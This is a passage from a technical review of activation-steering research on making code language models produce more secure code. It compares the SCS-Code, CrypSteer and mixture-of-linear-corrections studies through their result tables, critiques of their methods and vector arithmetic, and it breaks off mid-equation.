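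The scores also differ sharply between weakness types. Wendlinger and colleagues list results for ten of the types in CodeGuard+. With SCS-Code, Llama 3.1 produced an average of 9 secure programs out of 10 for SQL injection and 10 out of 10 for CWE-95, which concerns untrusted input passed to functions like `eval`. It produced no secure programs for CWE-94, the broader code injection category that includes `eval` flaws. It also produced none for CWE-117, in which an attacker forges log entries, although nearly all of those programs worked. The list has no unsteered results, so we can't tell which types the vector helped. But a vector said to represent security in general left some types completely unfixed, at least at this strength.

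### Vulnerability types and an event in a hometown

Wendlinger and colleagues also looked for differences between kinds of insecure code, and they do not claim that one direction captures everything a model represents about security. For this test they used only the insecure snippets, without a multiple-choice question, and read the activation at the last token. They sorted the snippets into four groups: insecure `eval` calls, insecure deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), memory errors and poor input validation. They then compressed Llama 3.1's activations to two dimensions and trained a linear classifier to identify each snippet's group.

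The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result, peaks at 0.72 at layer 14. Guessing among four equally common groups would score about 0.25. At layers 20 to 25, the scores are between 0.44 and 0.48, hardly above the 0.41 of the first layer, although the text of the study describes these subconcepts as emerging around those layers, later than the general security concept. The types separate best at about the same depth as secure and insecure answers do, so these scores don't support a sequence in which the model first represents security and then the kind of flaw.

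It is also unclear how much the classifier has to do with security. Snippets with `eval` share a word, and snippets about memory share functions and perhaps a language. The first layer's 0.41 suggests that surface features already help. Wendlinger and colleagues could easily check this with the corrected halves of their pairs. If a repaired deserialization program still lands in the deserialization group, the groups reflect what the programs are about and would barely separate fixed programs from broken ones.

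In the last experiment, Wendlinger and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from code to ordinary conversation, by asking Llama 3.1 what to consider when planning an event in one's hometown. When they subtracted the vector at three times normal strength, the model recommended a venue with suitable capacity, accessibility and amenities. When they added it at the same strength, the model also advised making sure the location was safe and complied with local regulations. The effect was weaker at lower strengths.

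They present this as a curiosity, and it is a single example, but local regulations have nothing to do with SQL injection. If the effect is real, the vector represents something broader than code security, perhaps caution or a concern with doing things properly. That would help explain the results on code, since a cautious programmer checks inputs and avoids risky functions, and may also write working programs more often. It would also fit the Llama 3.1 scores on CodeGuard+ rather well.

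## Ten kinds of cryptographic repair and one shared direction

The SCS-Code pairs mix many kinds of flaw, so a vector built from them can't show whether the fixes for different flaws have anything in common inside the model. Lu and colleagues instead took ten cryptographic mistakes one at a time, measured how a model's activations change when a program goes from each mistake to its repair, and looked for a direction that the ten changes share. Their method, CrypSteer, adds that direction during generation. Several earlier groups had built separate vectors for different weakness types, and Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether a single vector could replace several, at least within cryptography.

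Cryptography suits the question because the mistakes are common and the rules for spotting them are fairly clear. In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to write Java code for 48 tasks. About 70% of the programs misused a security API (the set of functions a library offers programmers). Newer models still often make these mistakes. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), by most of the team behind CrypSteer, detected misuse in 36.6% of valid programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 58.5% of those from Llama 3.3 70B when the prompt described only the task.

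### One decision changed at a time

The ten categories are adapted from those that Mousavi and colleagues found in ChatGPT's code. Three of the repairs replace a constant with a fresh random value: an encryption key, a salt (extra data mixed into a password before deriving a key from it) or an initialization vector (a starting value that makes identical messages encrypt differently). One replaces a general-purpose random number generator with a cryptographic one. Another increases the size of an RSA key, and another increases the number of key derivation rounds. Two replace a broken hash function with SHA-256, once for plain hashing and once inside an HMAC, a code that shows whether anyone has altered a message. Another moves a password out of the source code. The last replaces ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical output, with CBC, which avoids this.

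Five GPT models wrote 12,000 original programs, 300 for each combination of the ten categories with Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote each original as a secure and an insecure program in four code structures, giving 48,000 pairs. The structures differ in whether the security-relevant value is in a named variable or directly in the call, and whether the program constructs it in place or gets it from a helper function. Lu and colleagues checked that each insecure program contained only the intended mistake, and the first author inspected 3% of the programs by hand.

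The programs in each pair match much more closely than those in the SCS-Code example, where the secure program also switched libraries and printed its output. In one Python pair, the insecure program calls `hashes.Hash(hashes.SHA1())` and the secure one calls `hashes.Hash(hashes.SHA256())`. The lines that supply the message, finish the hash and print its length are the same in both.

Some confounds remain even so. In an example of a fixed encryption key, the insecure program uses the string `correct-horse-battery-staple-123`, based on a famous password from a web comic. This placeholder marks the program as a toy example as well as an insecure one. One model also wrote all the rewrites, so any habit that distinguishes its secure code from its insecure code can recur in all ten categories.

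To turn a pair into a vector, Lu and colleagues run each program through the model and average the activations over all tokens after the import lines. With $\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x)$ for this average, the repair vector for original program $i$ is

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\left[\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_{i,s}^{+}) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_{i,s}^{-})\right]$$

where $s$ runs over the four code structures. Averaging over the whole program picks up the after-effects of an edit too. In the hashing pair, the switch to SHA-256 changes the activations at the algorithm's name and also at the unchanged lines that finish the hash and print its length, because the model reads those lines in the light of what came before.

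The code structure hardly affects the result. Lu and colleagues took a category's direction from one structure and looked for its closest match among directions from the other three. The match belonged to the same category in at least 159 of 160 cases in every model.

### Repairs group by kind, not by language

Averaging the 300 repair vectors for each combination of language and category gives 40 directions per model. Lu and colleagues compared them in five open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters:

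| Model | Cosine, same repair in different languages | Cosine, different repairs in one language | Directions matched to the right repair | Longest average repair divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 40 of 40 | 19.2 |
| CodeGemma | 0.67 | 0.11 | 40 of 40 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 38 of 40 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.69 | 0.12 | 38 of 40 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.65 | 0.11 | 38 of 40 | 16.2 |

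Repairing a fixed key produces similar directions in Java and Python, while repairing a fixed key and repairing a weak hash in the same language produce nearly perpendicular ones. Lu and colleagues tried to match each of the 40 directions to one of ten references, one for each kind of repair, built from the other three languages. All six errors involved the choice of random number generator. The kind of repair accounted for 64% to 72% of the variation among the directions, and the language for about 5%.

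These results cast doubt on whether Wendlinger and colleagues' whole-dataset vectors agree between languages because the model has a general concept of security. If each kind of repair has its own direction in every language, pools with a similar mix of flaws will yield similar vectors whether or not the model has such a concept.

The small cosines between different repairs suggest that about 10% to 13% of each repair vector's squared length is common to all ten, by the same rough estimate used for the better-answer component in SCS-Code. The rest is specific to each repair.

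Even that may overstate how much the ten categories share, because some are closely related. Lu and colleagues note that the two hash repairs align with each other. If five of the 45 pairs of categories had a cosine of 0.5 and the other 40 had a cosine of zero, the average would be 0.056, about half the observed value.

Plain cosines can also understate how much two directions agree. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and tested whether the cosine between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. The plain cosine explained 56% of the variation, while a version that gives more weight to axes along which the activations vary a lot explained 98%. They attribute the gap to thousands of nearly inactive dimensions that add noise to the plain cosine and hide real agreement.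 They compared probes rather than steering vectors, but the same weighting would be worth trying on the repair vectors.

### Averaging vectors of very different lengths

The last column of the table matters for anyone who wants one direction from all ten repairs. Take two perpendicular repairs, one 19 times as long as the other, which is about the ratio between the extremes in Llama 3.1. Their average is

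$$\mathbf{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}(19, 1), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{m}, \mathbf{e}_1) = \frac{19}{\sqrt{19^2+1}} \approx 0.999, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{m}, \mathbf{e}_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{19^2+1}} \approx 0.05$$

where $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ are the directions of the long and the short repair. The average is practically the long repair under another name. A study that averaged the two and reported one "security direction" would have described one kind of fix.

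The vector for a repair averages over the whole program, so an edit that affects many tokens gives a longer vector than an edit to a single name or number, especially in a short program. The plain difference of means therefore gives more weight to repairs that affect a larger share of the program, and that share has little to do with how serious the flaw is.

CrypSteer first removes this weighting by scaling every repair vector to length one, so that $\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{d}_i / \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$. In the two-repair example, the average would then have a cosine of 0.71 with each repair vector.

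The second step is a singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main axes of a set of vectors. The first axis is the unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})^2$$

over all $N = 12{,}000$ repairs, and each later axis does the same while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average vector first. Lu and colleagues skip this so that zero still means "no change between the two programs". It is the right choice here, because subtracting the average would remove the very component that all the repairs share.

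The third step is to choose an axis and a direction along it. Squaring discards the sign, so the method doesn't determine whether an axis points from insecure to secure or the reverse. Lu and colleagues therefore consider the first ten axes with both signs, giving twenty candidates. For each one, they count the categories whose repairs have a positive average projection onto it, then keep the candidate with the highest count. If several tie, they keep the one with the best result in its worst category. The selected axis is the first in four of the models and the second in Qwen2.5.

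Choosing among ten axes and two signs for each can produce a "shared" direction by luck. If each category fell at random on one side or the other of each axis, there would be a 69% chance that at least one axis, with the better sign, aligned with eight or more of the ten categories. The chance would be 20% for nine or more and 2% for all ten. A high count is therefore weaker evidence of a shared direction when the method can pick from twenty candidates than when it has only one.

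Luck is an unlikely explanation for most of the result, partly because the first axis did best in four of the five models. If ten unit vectors all have a cosine of $c$ with one another, the axis along their average captures $(1+9c)/10$ of their squared length, and any perpendicular axis within their span captures $(1-c)/10$. With $c = 0.1$, that is 19% against 9%, so even a weak common component should come first. If the repairs were unrelated, every axis would capture 10% and the choice of first axis would be arbitrary. In practice, two closely related categories can also produce an axis that rivals the common one. Qwen2.5 has the lowest cosine between different repairs, so it is not surprising that the common axis came second there.

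Scaling the repairs to equal length and averaging them is simpler, involves no choice, and steers nearly as well.

### A held-out test that unrelated repairs could pass

Lu and colleagues next rebuilt the direction from 70% of the original programs and compared it with the repair vectors of the other 30%. Between 89% and 98% of the held-out repairs had a positive cosine with the direction, depending on the model, and the mean cosine was 0.32 to 0.34.

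Ten unrelated directions would also have a mean cosine of about 0.32 with their average, as in the earlier example of ten perpendicular fixes. Lu and colleagues don't provide this baseline. The test uses new programs but no new categories or tasks, so a direction that just averaged ten separate repairs could do equally well.

Comparing the two numbers directly understates CrypSteer's result, though, because the baseline describes clean category directions, while the measured value is an average over single repairs, which also vary from program to program. Suppose a single repair has a cosine of 0.7 with its category's average and the rest of it is unrelated to the shared direction. A mean cosine of 0.34 for single repairs then corresponds to 0.34/0.7, or 0.49, for the category averages, well above the baseline. With less variation between programs, that value would be closer to the baseline.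 The result is compatible with a common component, but it's weak evidence for one. The positive cosines between different categories are stronger evidence, because cosines between unrelated directions would average close to zero.

Lu and colleagues chose the layer using a harder test of reading. They trained linear probes to tell secure programs from insecure ones, leaving out one category or one language each time, and scored them by how often they ranked a secure program above an insecure one. They averaged the results for held-out categories and held-out languages with equal weight and picked the layer with the highest combined score, which was 0.78 to 0.82. Since a language score can't exceed 1, the average for held-out categories must be above 0.57 in Llama 3.1 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The combined score doesn't narrow this down further, so it is hard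 to say how well a probe trained without examples of weak hashes, for instance, can recognise one.

### Steering with one direction

The geometry does not settle the causal question, but the steering results are much stronger. Lu and colleagues wrote 200 new prompts, five for each combination of language and category, and sampled 30 programs per prompt. They added a vector at one layer, to the last prompt token and every generated token. For every method, they set the vector's length to $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the program averages spread in that model, so that all methods were compared at the same steering strength.

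They compared CrypSteer with three versions of difference of means. One builds a separate vector for each of the 40 combinations of language and category, another averages all the raw repair vectors, and the third scales them to equal length before averaging. The table gives the percentage of programs that make the target decision securely:

| Model | Unsteered | Separate vectors | Raw average | Equal-length average | CrypSteer | CrypSteer reversed |
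|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 62.1 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 | 33.2 |
| CodeGemma | 46.3 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 55.5 | 56.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 56.2 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 50.8 |

CrypSteer raises the rate by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points, and subtracting the same vector lowers it by 11 to 29 points. There is no control with random vectors, but the reversal partly makes up for this, since a vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to raise security when added and lower it when subtracted.

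As expected from the arithmetic, scaling the repairs to equal length before averaging improves on the raw average in all five models, by 0.9 to 3.9 points. The decomposition and the choice among twenty candidates add much less. CrypSteer's advantage over the equal-length average is statistically significant only for Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5, where the choice of the second axis looked most questionable, the equal-length average does slightly better.

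A program counts as secure only if it makes the target decision and makes it securely every time, so the gains do not come from empty files or missing features. Lu and colleagues also checked whether each program parses or compiles, imports real libraries and connects the required operations. Steering lowers the share of programs that pass these checks by 1.7 to 3.2 points in four of the five models. Among the programs that pass, the secure share still rises in all five models, from 65% to 82% in Llama 3.1 and from 69% to 73% in Qwen2.5-Coder, for example. On CodeGuard+, by contrast, SCS-Code improved Llama 3.1's joint score mainly because more programs worked.

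These checks are weaker than the unit tests in CodeGuard+, because nobody ran the programs. Lu and colleagues reviewed 500 outputs and found only 76 suitable for automatic functional testing. The security label also covers only one decision, so a program that hashes with SHA-256 can count as secure even if its password is hardcoded. Within those limits the labels are reliable. In a blinded review of 600 programs, the first author agreed with 97.3% of the security labels and 98.5% of the validity labels. Side effects do grow with steering strength, since doubling it lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid in four models.

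Lu and colleagues also used the SCS-Code multiple-choice prompt to build a vector from their own 48,000 pairs. In Llama 3.1, this vector reached 75.5%, and the difference from CrypSteer's 77.1% could be chance. It left the number of valid programs unchanged. In DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, it raised security by only 0.3 points. The test used CrypSteer's layer and strength for both methods, which may have put the multiple-choice vector at a disadvantage. Still, the Llama result suggests that the weak security gain on CodeGuard+ came less from the multiple-choice format than from the mixed pairs, the mixed tasks or the steering strength.

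### When the shared direction beats the matching one

Separate vectors should have an advantage, since each comes from the same language and the same mistake as the programs it steers. In four of the five models, the shared direction beats them on average. The details for two models show where:

| Repair | Llama 3.1: unsteered | Separate vectors | CrypSteer | DeepSeek: unsteered | Separate vectors | CrypSteer |
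|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random key | 55.2 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 46.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 |
| CBC instead of ECB | 73.2 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| Random initialization vector | 67.7 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Longer RSA key | 63.7 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 85.2 | 77.8 |
| Cryptographic random generator | 58.0 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| Random salt | 61.2 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
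| More rounds of key derivation | 64.7 | 67.8 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Password outside the source | 36.7 | 42.5 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 48.3 | 43.2 |
| SHA-256 for hashing | 74.0 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| SHA-256 in an HMAC | 66.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 84.2 |

Across all five models, CrypSteer raises security in 48 of the 50 combinations of model and category. The exceptions are random salts in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, where security falls by 6 points, and HMACs in Qwen2.5, where it falls by 2.

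The vectors for choosing a cryptographic random generator lower security on that task in all five models, while CrypSteer raises it in all five. In Llama 3.1, the vectors for key derivation add 3 points on their own task, while the shared direction adds 21. Lu and colleagues suggest that a repair vector contains both the security change and its interaction with the surrounding code, and that averaging over many repairs cancels the interaction.

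Another possible reason is that a repair vector reflects the result of a decision in the finished code, while steering has to influence the decision before the model makes it. Adding activations typical of a program that has already called a secure generator won't necessarily make the model call one. That would explain why a vector can identify a repair almost perfectly and still steer it poorly. It would also mean that the small part the repairs have in common is closer to whatever affects the choice.

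Truthfulness shows the opposite pattern. Ying and colleagues found both general and domain-specific truth directions in the same models. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most of the specific directions helped, while the general one did slight harm. They suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, useful for detection but not used by the model to produce answers. The comparison is imperfect because their general direction also covered sycophantic answers, which have little to do with factual questions, and all the effects were small. Still, CrypSteer steers better than the specific vectors in most models, which would not be expected of such a superposition.

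### Leaving one repair out

An average of unrelated fixes should do nothing for a fix left out of it. Lu and colleagues ran this test for every category. They also ran it with the target language left out at the same time, so that a direction for weak hashes in Python, for instance, came from the nine other repairs in Java, TypeScript and C#. The gains in percentage points over the unsteered model were:

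| Model | All repairs included | Target repair left out | Target repair and language left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| CodeGemma | 10.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Between 73% and 95% of the gain remains when the target repair is left out. This is the study's best evidence, and it rules out the simplest alternative to a shared direction, that the direction is an average of ten unrelated fixes and each task benefits only from its own share. Lu and colleagues kept the layer and steering strength they had derived from the full data, which leaks a little information about the omitted repair, but that could hardly explain gains of this size.

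The similarity between some categories is a bigger problem. Leaving out random salts still leaves random keys and random initialization vectors in the data, and those repairs also replace a constant with a call for random bytes. Similarly, leaving out one hash repair keeps the other in the data. Moving a password out of the source also replaces a literal string with a call, and CBC needs an initialization vector, which ECB does not. A direction that represented "call a function instead of writing a constant" could therefore transfer to about five of the ten categories without representing security.

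Lu and colleagues could separate these explanations by leaving out whole families of repairs, for example by building the direction from only the number and hash repairs and testing it on keys, salts and initialization vectors. They report the leave-one-out gains as averages over all ten categories, so we can't see whether repairs that don't closely resemble any other did worse.

### A concept or a useful average

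Steering with several unrelated vectors at once usually works badly, which is evidence for a real common component. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) merged vectors for five behaviours, including myopia, agreeableness and wealth-seeking, into a single vector for Llama 2. They tried eight ways of summing and averaging, and found substantial effects in the intended direction only for myopia. Dilution explains part of the failure, because an average of five perpendicular vectors contains only a fifth of each, whereas CrypSteer scales its direction back to full length. But summing the vectors avoids dilution, and it did not solve the problem either.

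Newer results are mixed. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two vectors together weakened the traits by at least 15%, often with one trait dominating. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding two nearly perpendicular vectors can work if each is added at its own best layer. *SYNC* (2026) describes a method called BILLY that averages several persona vectors at a single layer and still steers towards several creative perspectives at once. An average of different vectors can therefore be useful. But an average that beats the specific vectors on their own tasks, and also works on tasks that contributed nothing to it, is harder to explain unless the vectors have something in common.

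Lu and colleagues also tested how repairs combine. They wrote one program per language with ten cryptographic operations, each either secure or insecure, giving $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions. They measured how far each single repair moved the program's average activation along the shared direction, then added these effects to predict where versions with several repairs would fall along it. The median $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions explained, was 0.968 across the five models and four languages, with a low of 0.615 for CodeGemma in TypeScript.

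Much of this additivity follows from how the program's representation is measured. It is an average over the program's tokens, and each repair mainly changes the tokens of its own operation. The effects of renaming ten variables in ten separate functions would probably add up in much the same way, along almost any direction. The result still shows that the operations interfere little with one another.

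It also limits what the direction could represent. Security isn't additive in this way. An attacker needs only one way in, so a program with nine good decisions and a hard-coded key may be as exposed as one with ten bad decisions. A direction along which every repair counts separately measures how many good practices a program follows, not whether the program is secure. That count could still be a concept the model uses, and a useful one for steering.

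Successful steering can't by itself show what a direction represents, since very different vectors may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that any steering vector can be combined with a component that has no effect on later layers, leaving the output unchanged to a first approximation. In their experiments with five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding a random perpendicular vector made little difference. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosines ranged from -0.54 to 0.32. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that point in very different directions may have similar effects simply because neither has much effect. The general argument still holds, so CrypSteer's direction could include a large component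 that has no effect on the output, and the steering results would look the same.

Lu and colleagues could, without new data, subtract the shared component from each category's vector and steer with what remains. If the remainders have little effect, the shared component produces most of the steering effect. If they steer well, each kind of repair also has an effective direction of its own. In a related experiment on truth, Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations and found that probes could still detect truth within one domain but performed near chance on the others.

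Finding out what the common component represents requires a separate test, using edits that look like the repairs but don't affect security. Examples include switching from SHA-256 to SHA-512, replacing a fixed window title with a call to a settings file, and shuffling a playlist with a cryptographic random generator. If raising a file buffer from 1,024 to 2,048 bytes moved the activations as far along the direction as raising an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, the direction would be tracking the number.

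## Separate vectors for separate vulnerability types

Within cryptography, one shared direction mostly did better than separate vectors for each mistake. Groups working on a wider range of flaws have often built one vector per weakness type instead. A single vector may fail outside cryptography, or separate vectors may just be convenient because the datasets are already sorted by CWE number. Finding out would require testing both approaches on the same tasks. No group discussed here did this for a broad range of weaknesses, although one came close unintentionally.

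### Nine probes and nine corrections

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models. Its paired programs come from SVEN, a dataset by He and Vechev that covers nine CWE types. Four types occur mostly in Python: path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder), command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The other five, including integer overflow and writing outside the bounds of memory, occur mostly in C.

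For each vulnerability type, Yu and colleagues train a linear probe on the last-token activations of 50 to 150 programs. The probe has one row of weights for "secure" and one for "vulnerable". They then compute a correction in one of four ways. The first is the difference of means. The second is the probe's normal vector, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{secure}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{vulnerable}}$, which is the direction that moves the probe's output toward "secure" fastest. The third is the same normal vector, computed after compressing the activations to between 50 and 100 numbers, because a probe with thousands of weights easily overfits so few examples. The fourth is a small neural network that takes the current activation and outputs a correction, so it has no fixed direction.

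During generation, the method adds a correction only when the matching probe signals risk:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha(t)\sum_{j \in R(\mathbf{h})}\Delta\mathbf{h}_j$$

Here $\Delta\mathbf{h}_j$ is the correction for type $j$, $R(\mathbf{h})$ is the set of types whose probes detect a risk in the current activation, and $\alpha(t)$ decays exponentially with the number of tokens $t$ already written. Yu and colleagues added the decay because the effects of steering build up over a long output. Without it, the 7B model's programs were slightly more secure (85.8% against 84.3%), but its score on HumanEval, a set of ordinary Python exercises, dropped from 82.0% to 69.6%.

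The probes detect vulnerable code better than the models do when asked directly. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | Asking the model | Probe, code only | Probe, with worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51 | 66 | 69 |
| 7B | 49 | 68 | 79 |
| 14B | 40 | 75 | 82 |

When asked, the 14B model scores below chance, partly because 27% of its answers did not follow the required format. Labelled examples of vulnerable and secure code in the prompt helped the probes in the last column. A model writing a program normally has no such examples, so the middle column may be the better guide to how the probes perform during steering.

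The results for single types are much less reliable. Every accuracy and F1 score that Yu and colleagues list for a single type is consistent with a test set of ten programs, five vulnerable and five repaired. Guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time, so a score of 70% on integer overflow is little evidence that the probe does better than chance. Averages over several types are more reliable. In the two larger models, the probes average about 88% to 93% on the four Python types and 66% to 74% on the five C types.

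Nine probes together can often raise false alarms even if each one is fairly accurate. Suppose each raises a false alarm on 21% of secure activations, in line with the 7B model's 79% accuracy, and the errors are independent. At least one probe then fires on secure code $1 - 0.79^9 \approx 88\%$ of the time, and about two fire on average, so a rule meant to leave secure code alone would rarely do so. The real false alarm rate could be higher or lower, since each probe learned only from finished programs with one weakness or its repair. That training doesn't determine how an SQL injection probe responds to a half-written sorting function. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the probes fire, so we don't know how selective the mixture is in practice.

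### Most of the gain is in one model

To test generation, Yu and colleagues ran CodeQL on the programs and counted a program as secure if it contained none of the main CWE types. All figures are percentages:

| Correction | 3B, secure | 7B, secure | 14B, secure | 7B, secure when subtracted | 7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Difference of means | 84.7 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
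| Probe normal | 83.3 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Reduced probe normal | 85.0 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Trained network | 84.9 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 75.9 | 81.2 |

The abstract lists an 8.9% security gain on the 7B model together with a 2.1% gain on HumanEval, but no single version of the method achieved both. The trained network produced the 8.9-point gain, and the two probe normals produced the 2.1-point gain. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 2.1 points is three or four problems.

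The difference-of-means result is more relevant to the question of directions than the headline result. It shows a gain of 7.2 points on the 7B model, so fixed vectors can achieve most of the network's gain. But no version gains more than 1.2 points on the 3B model or 0.7 on the 14B model. The paper reports no error margins and doesn't use random vectors as a control. HumanEval also tests functional correctness on different programs from the ones checked for security, so a steered program could avoid SQL injection by not querying the database without lowering either score.

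The security score apparently also falls when programs are unusable, so some of the gain in the successful versions could come from fewer broken programs. In one failed version, Yu and colleagues mapped the finished correction back to full size with a step that adds the dataset's average activation. That step is correct for an activation, because compression subtracts the average first, but wrong for a difference between two activations, where the average should cancel. The correction therefore still contained the average activation. The security score fell to 6.3% and HumanEval to 19.8%, and they say this version failed to produce reasonable output. They take this as a sign that the model's activation space is "elaborate", but the leftover average seems enough to explain the result.

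Yu and colleagues also tried the probe normals from Qwen2.5-Coder on Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general-purpose model with the same internal dimensions. Security rose by 2.7 points in the 3B model and 0.3 in the 7B model, but fell by 5.4 in the 14B model. Subtracting the vectors also lowered security in the 14B model, so they probably just disrupted the model. The 7B model lost 3.8 points on HumanEval. The paper's introduction says that the vectors often transfer between models, which somewhat overstates these results.

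### An accidental pooled vector

Yu and colleagues never built a single vector from all nine vulnerability types, but two of their experiments come close, because adding nine fixed vectors at every token is the same as adding their sum.

In the first experiment, they removed the condition, so that the corrections applied whether or not a probe detected a risk. With the probe normals, the 7B model wrote secure programs 81.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% with the condition and 76.8% unsteered. If removing the condition means adding all nine vectors, as the formula implies, this crude pooled vector achieved about two thirds of the gain (4.9 of 7.5 points). Without the condition, the HumanEval score also fell to 77.0%, 2.9 points below the unsteered model's.

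The sum was at a disadvantage, though, because adding vectors can make the steering stronger. Nine perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector three times as long as each one, or about four times as long if each pair has a cosine of 0.1. Yu and colleagues don't report adjusting the strength to compensate. The lower scores could therefore come from information lost in pooling, steering too strongly, or steering when nothing was wrong.

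In the second experiment, they subtracted the sum to make the code less secure. With the probe normals, the 7B model's share of secure programs instead rose from 76.8% to 80.4%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the nine vectors may cancel on some critical directions. That would require some of them to point against each other, since a sum of perpendicular vectors contains each one in full. The paper doesn't report the cosines between the vectors, which would show whether any do. Another possibility is that the probe normals are poor steering directions, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. Subtracting the differences of means did lower security, by 1.3 points in the 7B model and 5.0 in the 3B model.

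Adding the probe normals made the 7B model's code look safer, and so did subtracting them. Part of the 7.5-point gain may therefore not depend on which way the vectors point.

A fair comparison would keep the probes and the decay and change only the vector. Whenever a probe fires, one version would add the vector for that vulnerability type, and the other would add one pooled vector used for all types, scaled to the same length. If both versions did equally well, the benefit would come from the timing of the steering, and a separate vector for each type would be unnecessary.

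Evidence from reading activations suggests that a single pooled vector is worth trying. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) reports that in 87% to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable program lies further along a single vulnerability direction than its secure partner. The result held in eight models and three datasets, including SVEN. Comparing partners is easier than judging a program on its own, because what the two programs share cancels out. As with CrypSteer's held-out repairs, an average of unrelated fixes could also pass this test, so the result is compatible with either one concept or nine separate ones.

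### Flaws that a model can explain and still writes

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, a 2026 preprint by Sandoval and colleagues, gives a reason for steering one weakness at a time. According to its abstract, models that write insecure code can correctly identify and explain the vulnerability when asked. The abstract places the failure in the final layer. Security representations are present from the earliest layers but have no effect until the last, where they compete with output formatting requirements. Using a separate steering vector for each vulnerability type reduces insecure generation by "up to 74%", and the result covers five models, three architecture families and six vulnerability types.

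The reported "up to 74%" is the best case, not the average. The claim that the fix generalises means that the same method worked for six vulnerability types, with a separate vector for each. The abstract mentions no test of one type's vector on another. In *The Format-Reliability Gap*, a blog post about the study, Sandoval (2026) lists as an open question whether the vectors can be combined "without stepping on each other" when a program faces several risks. A second post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, adds that other unsafe behaviours may be less neatly confined to one layer.

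The claim that models recognise their own flaws seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, whose models did no better than chance when asked whether code was vulnerable. But Yu and colleagues tested repaired programs as well as vulnerable ones, so a model that called everything vulnerable would be right half the time. Their smallest CodeLlama model did roughly this, correctly flagging 64% of vulnerable programs but clearing only 10% of the repaired ones. Such a model would seem to recognise flaws if it were tested only on insecure code. This could explain the Surgical Repair result if its models also failed to clear secure code, but the abstract does not include that result. Differences between the models and programs in the two studies may also explain the disagreement.

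### What a vector can do at the last layer

Yu and colleagues got their best results at the last attention block, and Surgical Repair places the failure at the final layer. This matters for the choice between one vector and many, because steering works differently there. After the last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the results determine how likely each token is to come next. If we add a steering vector at this point, the scores become

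$$U(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) = U\mathbf{h} + \alpha U\mathbf{v}$$

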